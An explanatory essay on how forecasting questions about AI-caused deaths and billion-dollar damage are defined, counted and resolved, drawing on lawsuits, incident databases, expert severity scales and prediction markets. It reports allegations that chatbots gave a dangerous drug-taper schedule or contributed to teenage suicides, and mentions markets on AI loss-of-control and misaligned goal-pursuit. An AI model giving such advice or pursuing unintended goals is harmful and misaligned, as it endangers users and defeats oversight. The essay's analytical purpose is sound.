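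The main evidence of harm from chatbots comes from individual cases, which are hard to count for a different reason. In October 2026, the parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine in about 25 days, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She died in February, around two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was an old one it had since withdrawn. No court had ruled on the allegations when the article appeared.

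If the parents are right, her death resembles an indirect death after a hurricane. Epilepsy killed her, but bad advice removed her protection, much as a blackout can stop a patient's oxygen supply. The recorded cause of death doesn't mention a chatbot, so anyone searching death records for AI would miss her case.

Another lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his family, police identified prolonged philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. A police finding would be stronger evidence than the family's allegation alone, but a careful counter would want to see the police report. "Contributing factor" is also a lower standard than the but-for test.

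The companies dispute some of these claims and have settled others. OpenAI argued, in response to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, and its partner Google settled two lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers aged 13 and 14. Neither company admitted liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. Someone counting deaths can infer very little from a settlement, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it would have won.

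Counting lawsuits instead of deaths doesn't work either, because one lawsuit can involve two deaths or none, and several families could sue over one shooting. Hindustan Times lists a lawsuit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, in which two people died, and another over a man who survived after his wife allegedly used ChatGPT to plan his poisoning. The three lawsuits against OpenAI that the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October covered harm to mental health as well as Habib's death.

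A counter could use any of these standards:

- every death that a lawsuit blames on a chatbot
- deaths in which a coroner, police force or other official investigator finds that a chatbot contributed
- deaths for which a court holds the company responsible

The first is quick but includes claims that may fail. The last is slow and depends on who can afford to sue, and a court might reject a claim for legal reasons unrelated to whether the chatbot contributed. For a forecasting question, the second is probably the best compromise, provided the criteria allow investigators a year or two after the deadline to finish. Wan's parents sued eight months after she died, so a question that closed in the summer of 2026 could easily have missed her death.

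Excess deaths are unlikely to help. The United States has nearly 50,000 suicides a year, so 50 more would raise the total by about 0.1%, far less than its usual change from year to year. Even once the person counting has chosen a standard, whether the deaths form one event depends on the question's aggregation rule.

### What "$1 billion of damage" includes

Money looks easier to count, but the word "damage" can cover at least four things.

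Property damage is the cost of repairing or replacing what the event damaged or destroyed. Lost business is the profit a company would have made if it had been able to operate. This is harder to estimate, because some customers only postpone their purchases and others go to a competitor, which gains what the first company loses. Stolen funds have an exact value at the time of the theft, but the resolver needs to know whether to subtract money the victim later recovers, such as the funds Binance froze or intercepted. A fall in share price measures how much less investors think the company is worth.

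Measures of financial loss can overlap. Suppose an AI system's error destroys $200 million of a manufacturer's machinery and stops production, which costs the company another $400 million in profit. Its market value then falls by $900 million, partly because of these losses and partly because investors expect customers to leave. The machinery and lost profit add up to $600 million. Including the fall in market value brings the total to $1.5 billion, which passes a $1 billion threshold but counts much of the loss twice.

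Share prices can also fall when nothing has gone wrong with an AI system. In January 2025, technology shares lost around $1 trillion in value after a capable and apparently cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention. Investors lost money, but the model worked, and its low price was good for people who wanted to use AI. If such losses counted, a successful product launch could make a question about disasters resolve Yes. A Manifold question on whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070 didn't explicitly exclude them, though its creator presumably meant something more destructive.

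Manifold's question about $1 billion of losses does generally exclude them. It doesn't count a fall in a company's share price caused by its AI saying something embarrassing, or a temporary, "zero-sum" crash like the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the same afternoon. Anyone who sold at the bottom of that crash lost money to the buyers.

Being "zero-sum" is a weak reason by itself to exclude a loss, because theft is also zero-sum and few people would exclude it. The quick recovery is a better reason, because a resolver who used the lowest price would record an enormous loss that most shareholders never suffered. The rule is harder to apply if a bank's AI system buys shares at absurd prices and the bank permanently loses $1.5 billion to other traders. That loss would be zero-sum but not temporary, so the creator would have to decide whether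 "generally" excluded it.

Inflation also affects the threshold. Both Metaculus questions on AI malfunction use 2021 dollars, so if prices are 25% higher when the event happens, the $1 billion threshold becomes $1.25 billion. Manifold's question doesn't mention inflation, so a $1.1 billion loss at that time would meet its threshold but not Metaculus's. Question writers who adjust for inflation should name the price index and, for damage abroad, the date of the exchange rate.

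### Deaths or dollars

Most of these questions join the two thresholds with "or", so an event needs to reach only one of them. The probability that it does is

P(deaths or money) = P(deaths) + P(money) − P(both)

If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that deaths will reach the threshold, a 30% chance that damage will, and a 10% chance that both will, the forecast that at least one will should be 40%. A reader who sees only the 40% can't tell how likely the forecaster thinks the deaths are. This is a serious drawback when the forecast comes from a survey and policymakers want to know what kind of disaster to prepare for.

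Dividing each money threshold by the number of deaths beside it shows how differently question writers have balanced the two.

| Question or law | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| Metaculus, companion question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
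| LEAP Wave 9 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The last column indicates which threshold an event is likely to reach first, though it probably wasn't meant as a price for a life. In LEAP's question, a crash that killed 50 people would count, while a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody wouldn't.

An "or" also ignores near misses on both sides. If an event killed 60 people and caused $500 million of damage, it would fall short of both Metaculus thresholds. Manifold's question combines them instead, by treating each death as $10 million of damage:

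60 × $10 million + $500 million = $1.1 billion

This is over $1 billion, so the question would resolve yes. Any event that kills 100 people or causes $1 billion of damage also passes Manifold's test, so if the criteria are otherwise identical, a yes on Manifold's question must be at least as likely as a yes on the "or" version.

Under the combined rule, injuries have no fixed value, so an accident that left 5,000 people paralysed might count only for its medical bills. The rule can also count a death twice, once at the fixed value of $10 million and again when the company pays compensation. If 95 people died and the company paid each family $1 million, the deaths would add $950 million and the payments $95 million, for a total of $1.045 billion. A resolver should leave out the payments because the $10 million already covers the death, but Manifold's criteria don't address this.

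Governments regularly put a price on lives when they compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it should prevent, although some people will object to pricing lives at all. A stated price is easier to criticise than one implied by separate thresholds for deaths and money.

### Tangible and intangible harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, presents a framework that classes both deaths and financial losses as tangible harm. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as psychological suffering, discrimination or damage to democratic norms, generally can't be observed directly, although its effects sometimes can. For example, if a child cries after watching a violent video, a bystander can see the tears but not the harm, which might also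 occur without tears.

The framework is based on a year of work in which CSET's annotators classified about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed viewers, while others might say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

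One incident can involve both tangible and intangible harm. In the Dutch benefits scandal, families' debts were tangible, while the unequal treatment of people with a second nationality was intangible. Intangible harm can also lead to tangible harm, for instance when someone pays for treatment after psychological abuse. The medical bill could be counted, but it would measure the suffering poorly, since a person who can't afford treatment has no bill.

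Courts sometimes put a dollar value on intangible harm. The Nation reports that a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman whose use of Instagram and YouTube as a child had harmed her mental health. It would take 167 awards of that size to exceed $1 billion. But awards can include money meant to punish the company, and courts can reduce or overturn them on appeal. A forecaster who used awards to measure harm would partly be predicting how juries and judges behave.

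Hoffmann and Frase also found that harm that has happened is harder to distinguish from harm that might happen when the harm is intangible. They stopped separating the two when they adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database. That is reasonable for research, but someone resolving a forecast question has to decide whether the harm occurred.

### Lives, money and democracy on one scale

The MIT-led study of 272 experts used a single scale for all these harms. The study followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. The scale draws on CSET's framework and has five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, has published it in full. Three of the ten kinds illustrate how it works.

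| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
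| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, which let the researchers compare very different dangers. Power centralisation, which mainly threatens institutions, had a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, close to the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, which threaten lives. Power centralisation would probably have looked much less serious on a scale limited to deaths and money.

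That comparison is accurate only to the extent that the columns match in severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The columns for deaths and money don't match well either, since the catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to only $100,000 per death.

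The scale also has a gap for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the upper limit of the severe level at $10 billion. Experts can still estimate probabilities despite the gap, but a resolver couldn't classify an actual loss of $50 billion.

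This scale doesn't add harms together either. If an event causes several kinds of harm, the most severe one determines its level. A disaster that killed 900,000 people, cost $9 billion and brought down a democracy would be rated severe, the same as one that killed 100 people and caused no other harm.

The democracy column would be the hardest to resolve. Many people would say that election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns have already happened, so a question about the minor level could resolve yes at once. The wording of the top levels leaves more room for disagreement. Suppose the government of a large country uses AI surveillance to suppress the opposition and cancels elections in 2029. That fits the severe level, but it would be catastrophic if it amounted to authoritarian lock-in. A resolver in 2030 couldn't yet know whether it did, because that depends on whether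 anyone can remove the government later.

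## Who settles the question, and on what evidence

Even when a question carefully defines an event, a cause and a death, someone has to find out what happened and apply the definitions. Public incident databases seem a natural place to start. Manifold's question about a loss-of-control incident in 2026 lists the AI Incident Database as a resolution source, along with court documents, regulatory filings and major news outlets.

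### What a database entry establishes

An entry in the AI Incident Database shows that somebody publicly alleged harm and that an editor judged the evidence adequate for a record. Atherton and McGregor say that the database doesn't independently adjudicate every claim, and that an incident's title isn't a finding of legal liability or technical causation. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting anything, editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the record or remove it.

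Incident 1347 shows how this could mislead a resolver into treating an entry as proof of an AI malfunction. In January 2026 an automated shuttle bus was giving a demonstration ride in Washington, D.C., when a Tesla driver reportedly made an illegal lane change and hit it from behind. According to the AI Incident Database, officials said the shuttle's automated system had functioned appropriately.

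The OECD's monitor has the same limitation. OECD's *Tesla Manager Alleges Unsafe AI Oversight in Self-Driving Vehicle Testing* (2026), a partly machine-written entry, describes a lawsuit in which a former manager alleges that Tesla tested its self-driving software in Houston with too few staff and that this led to at least one crash. The entry is good evidence that the lawsuit exists, but much weaker evidence of what caused the crash.

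Requiring a news report as well doesn't always add independent evidence. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline said that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the article to the blog post, so a resolver who treated the two as separate sources would have counted the same source twice.

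The database is still useful for finding candidate events, because each record leads to the reports behind it. It is much less useful for showing that nothing happened. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records isn't evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents.

### Driverless cars: media reports and mandatory reports

Atherton and McGregor also warn against presenting incident counts as safety rates without a measure of how much people use the systems. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, tested how much the database could reveal about driverless cars, for which California has better data. Companies testing these cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties.

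The researchers borrowed an idea from public health, where agencies declare the phase of an epidemic even when case counts are incomplete. They defined six phases for AI incidents, ranging from no recorded occurrences, through rapid expansion, to rare and well-controlled incidents. They used the same statistical rules to assign each month a phase twice, once from the database and once from California's collision reports.

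The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the classifications would match if each kept its own mix of phases but the months were unrelated. Here it was 9.7%, so

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

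A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On this evidence, the database's monthly pattern is almost useless for inferring the pattern in the official reports. Delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

The comparison makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as 85 months, although their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never appears in California's data, so they could not have matched. In the other 39 months the classifications agreed 13 times, or in a third of cases, which is better but still poor. The database also includes some crashes outside California and crashes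 of Teslas under human supervision, so the two series don't cover quite the same events.

Reading the reports worked better than running statistics on them. From the database alone, the researchers identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This suggests that a knowledgeable person can learn more by reading the records than by applying a formula to them. But the researchers did the reading themselves after comparing the two datasets, so their success is weak evidence that an independent panel would have reached the same conclusions.

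A question about driverless cars in California should therefore use the mandatory reports. For most other AI systems, forecasters have no equivalent to consult. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the EU's AI Act doesn't require authorities to publish the serious incidents that companies report, and the laws in California and New York don't require public disclosure either. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 37 people on Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) was a 58.5% chance that the US government would have a public list of AI safety incidents at the start of 2030.

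### Deepfakes, where there is nothing to check against

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated how available deepfake tools were from the number of users who had "starred" eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They adjusted for media attention with Google search data, then looked for abrupt changes in what remained.

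The researchers found a lasting rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. For the next 43 months, the adjusted level stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run average. The result held when they changed several of the statistical settings. But GitHub stars are a rough measure of use, because someone who makes a deepfake with a commercial app doesn't interact with the GitHub projects.

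The phase labels would also make a forecasting question hard to resolve. Under the full six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 was "endemic and mitigated", meaning persistent but under some control. The researchers preferred "endemic and unmitigated", because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the underlying risk. Both labels are defensible, so a question on whether deepfake fraud will be "unmitigated" in 2028 could resolve either way on the same data.

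### Forecasting the count itself

A forecaster could avoid disputes over individual records by predicting how many the AI Incident Database will contain. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In January 2026 a team from a forecasting hackathon predicted that the annual number would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with a change in the growth rate around 2021. In outline, the model is

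log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

where a, b and c are numbers that the team estimated from past data. After 2021, this multiplies the expected count by the same factor every year. A second model divided the total among types of risk, and thousands of incidents a year would come mainly from misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety. The team then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to produce a range that should contain the true count nine times out of ten.

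A sixfold rise over five years means growth of about 43% a year, and an elevenfold rise about 62%. Actual growth in 2025 was 55%, which is within that range, but the model had already used some of that year's data. When the team tested the method on 2022 to 2024, it didn't beat a simple projection of recent averages in every year, although it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The model also assumes that growth continues without limit and that new laws have no effect.

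More basically, the count depends on a few editors. The hackathon team noted that a single person had compiled half of the reports. A Poisson model assumes that incidents arrive independently, so with 362 expected incidents the standard deviation is only √362, or about 19. Atherton's decision to search Kosovo's local press added at least 15 records by itself. The team widened its ranges to reflect past errors, which helps, but it can't predict from past errors what an editor will research next.

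According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, the database also continues to update its figures for earlier years. Anyone writing a question about "incidents in 2027" therefore has to specify whether it covers incidents that happened that year or records that editors created that year, and the date on which the resolver will take the count.

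The choice of database matters even more. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

The number of recorded incidents can be a poor measure of harm, even when it is forecast perfectly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two records for 2024, covering two cases of harm, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. The number of records rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose at least five-thousandfold, largely because a few of the 2025 records described large groups of users instead of individuals.

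### When the author decides

If no database can settle a question, a person has to decide how it resolves. On Manifold this is usually the question's author, who knows what they meant by the question but may apply it in ways that traders don't expect.

One market on Manifold asked about a prediction that the first real AI safety incident was about to happen. A trader wrote that they would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the outcome didn't depend on the judgment of the market's author, because they had found several of the author's past resolutions questionable. The trader evidently thought an incident was less likely than the market price implied, but the risk of a bad ruling made the bet unattractive.

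The trader then created a stricter market, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, and soon faced a similar complaint. The market counted an incident as misaligned behaviour only if there was unambiguous proof that an AI system had intentionally pursued goals its users and developers didn't want. Another trader objected that evidence about AI is never that direct, so people would learn more about the resolver than about AI from the market. The objector suggested either starting the question with "Will I believe that" or relying on a public incident repository. The market's creator replied that for most options, official confirmation of AI's direct involvement would be enough, a much lower standard than the objector had feared.

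An author who bets also has a conflict of interest. In another Manifold market, the author placed larger and larger bets on yes, and traders feared a fraudulent resolution until Manifold's staff promised to correct any that occurred. Manifold's $1 billion question did not have this problem because its author promised not to bet.

That author was still unsure whether to resolve borderline years as N/A or as 50%. The choice affects prices long before anything happens. Suppose a trader expects a 10% chance of a clear AI disaster by the deadline, a 20% chance of only a borderline one and a 70% chance of neither.

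| Ruling on a borderline event | Fair price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| No | 10% |
| N/A | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| Yes | 30% |

If a borderline event resolves N/A, traders get their money back, so the fair price depends only on the other outcomes and is 10 / (10 + 70), or 12.5%. The rule for borderline events can triple the price, from 10% to 30%, even if the trader's beliefs about what will happen stay the same.

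An N/A resolution for one year can also lead to N/A for later years. If the only candidate for the $1 billion question is a borderline event in 2026, that event also falls before every later deadline, so under the author's rule the question could resolve as N/A for all of them.

### Platforms, councils and language models

A platform's staff are less likely than a question's author to have a stake in the result, and more likely to be there in ten years. Manifold's question about 1,000 deaths leaves borderline cases to the good-faith judgement of the creator or the site's moderators. The platform can also take over resolution completely, as it did with Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. That question began as a disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano, who gave a probability below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave one above 16%. It was to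 resolve yes if either acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. An acknowledgement from Christiano would have been convincing because it went against his forecast, but Yudkowsky had an interest in making one.

But platform staff usually aren't experts in accident investigation, and they have many other questions to resolve. For disputes that need expertise, forecasters have proposed a "resolution council", a standing group of senior AI researchers whose judgements any forecasting project could use. The council could settle questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether existing methods would have produced a superhuman Othello program by a deadline if someone had tried to train one. An AI incident question with a but-for test needs a similar judgement.

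Several resolvers should make fewer mistakes than one. If each of three members has an 80% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right with a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. But unclear criteria could mislead all three in the same way, and then a majority vote adds little. A council also has to last. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Such questions are awkward for a council too, because by 2032 its members may have retired or taken jobs at the companies they have to judge.

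Language models are a cheaper alternative. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses them to write and resolve questions at scale. Earlier automated systems relied on regularly published data such as weather and share prices. A language model could quickly search thousands of reports for deaths linked to one product. But it would be a poor final judge of a disputed cause, because it would have the same incomplete reports as everyone else and couldn't question witnesses.

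### A panel that votes later

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, tried another solution. It wanted to know how fast AI would progress by 2030, but people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast it was. So the survey asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would say. titotal, a blogger, credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing that the report had confused three different questions:

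- How likely is it that AI progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
- What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid" in 2030?

The survey asked for the percentage of the panel. A footnote described the result as a probability about the panel's answer, while the main text reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a world closest to the rapid scenario.

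titotal shows with an example why the difference matters. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer, and if it isn't, a 20% chance. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

which is well above the expert's 23% for rapid progress itself.

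When a question asks for a percentage of panellists, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same expert thinks 86% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will if it isn't. If the rule penalises the square of the error, as LEAP's does, the best answer is the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each future is, or about 35%. If it penalises the absolute error, the best answer is 20%, the figure for the more likely future.

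The published figure of 23% is consistent with very different views on the chance of rapid progress. If every expert made those assumptions about the panel and answered the question as written, an answer of 23% would imply that they saw only about a 5% chance. If they misread the question as asking for their own view, it would mean they saw a 23% chance. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, which is understandable because it was three and a half pages long.

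The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, defended asking experts to predict the panel's choice. Researchers can score such a prediction, and it separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what that person expects other experts to conclude. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so the error had little effect on them.

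The defence justifies adding a question that can be scored, but not dropping the direct question. titotal suggests asking experts both how likely rapid progress is and what they expect the panel to say. The same would work for AI incidents, with experts giving their own probability that AI will cause a disaster, then predicting whether a later panel will agree that it did.

### How ambiguity changes a probability

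The panel example is a special case of something that affects every question with a fallible resolver. A forecast of yes combines two ways to get there:

P(yes) = P(harm) × P(yes ruling if harm) + P(no harm) × P(yes ruling if no harm)

Suppose one forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI will kill 50 people by the deadline. She expects a cautious resolver, with a 70% chance of recognising the disaster if it happens and a 5% chance of wrongly ruling yes if it doesn't. Her forecast should be

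0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18%

A second forecaster sees only a 10% chance of the disaster but expects a more generous resolver, with chances of 90% and 10%. His forecast should be

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%

They agree on the question and disagree by a factor of two about the danger. A policymaker who saw only the 18% couldn't tell.

The forecast can also change even if the danger stays the same. If a comment from the resolver, like the one on Manifold about driverless cars, raised the first forecaster's estimate of the chance of a mistaken yes from 5% to 15%, her forecast would rise from 18% to 26%.

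Resolution errors distort forecasts of rare disasters most. If a harm has a 1% chance of occurring, and the resolver has a 90% chance of recognising it if it occurs and a 2% chance of mistakenly answering yes if it doesn't, the probability of a yes resolution is about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of that comes from mistaken yeses.

Clear criteria reduce the problem but rarely remove it. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, which counted him as out if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that could include missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift. Thousands of markets resolve every month, so some will depend on a case like this.

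Prices can also be wrong for simpler reasons. At one point, Manifold traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The first chance can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A trader could have bought "yes" on the smaller disaster for 55 cents and "no" on the larger for 44, spending 99 cents for a payout of at least a dollar. But the guaranteed profit was only a cent, in play money, and the trader might have had to wait until 2029 for it. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, so small differences between such prices mean very little.

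### Evidence that arrives late

A forecast question should set a later deadline for the evidence than for the harm. A Metaculus question on an AI disaster, by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved no on 15 January 2025. Two weeks is long enough to confirm a disaster that everyone would notice, but not to confirm the cause of deaths that coroners still have to investigate.

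Manifold's loss-of-control question has conflicting rules on incidents discovered late. A trader asked whether incidents from earlier in 2026 would count if someone uncovered them later, and the reply was that any incident in 2026 counts. But the criteria also require public documentation by 31 December 2026, which would exclude an incident that happened in November 2026 and came to light in January 2027.

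Manifold's *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?* is better in this respect because it allows up to 12 months after the incident for evidence to emerge. For a series of deaths, a single final date for all the evidence is simpler, since the series has no single day from which to count.

### A question written in full

The following question puts these choices together.

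> Will a fault in one AI product kill at least 50 people between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031? A fault is a specific kind of behaviour that the product's maker didn't intend, and the behaviour that caused the deaths must come at least partly from a machine-learning model, not entirely from rules written by programmers. Deaths count together if they result from the same fault in the same product, including later versions that still have the fault, and all occur within a single 365-day period. A death counts if the person would probably not have died when they did had the product worked without the fault, even if human negligence also contributed. Deaths don't count if someone used the product in order to kill other people. Investigators must have established each death individually, whether direct or indirect; injuries, financial losses and estimates of excess deaths don't count. For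 each death, a court, coroner, regulator or official accident investigator must have found that the fault contributed. Lawsuits, settlements, news reports and database entries can lead the resolvers to a finding but can't replace one. The question resolves no if the findings that officials have published by 31 December 2033 don't meet the threshold. An accident investigator, an epidemiologist and a machine-learning engineer, all named before the question opens, decide by majority vote and publish their reasons. None of them may bet on the question or work for an AI developer, and the question names a substitute for each.

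Under the cause and evidence rules, officials establish that the fault contributed to each death, and the resolvers decide whether the person would probably have lived without it and whether the findings describe the same fault. The resolvers still have to use some judgement, but much less than if the question were only whether AI "caused a disaster".

This clarity comes with a bias towards no. Suppose an AI fault kills 70 people and officials establish the cause in 60% of the cases. Only 42 deaths count, so the question resolves no. Countries with few coroners or secretive governments will produce fewer findings, so the same fault could count in one country but not in another. A long blackout could kill hundreds of people who appear only in estimates of excess deaths, and those deaths would not count either.

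It also leaves out terrorism, deliberate military strikes and purely financial disasters such as the theft from Binance in October 2026. A product that kills 40 people a year for five years would never reach the threshold, and neither lost jobs nor worse information quality can count. Forecasters would have to wait until the end of 2033 for the question to resolve as "no", so it is a slow way to find out who forecasts well.
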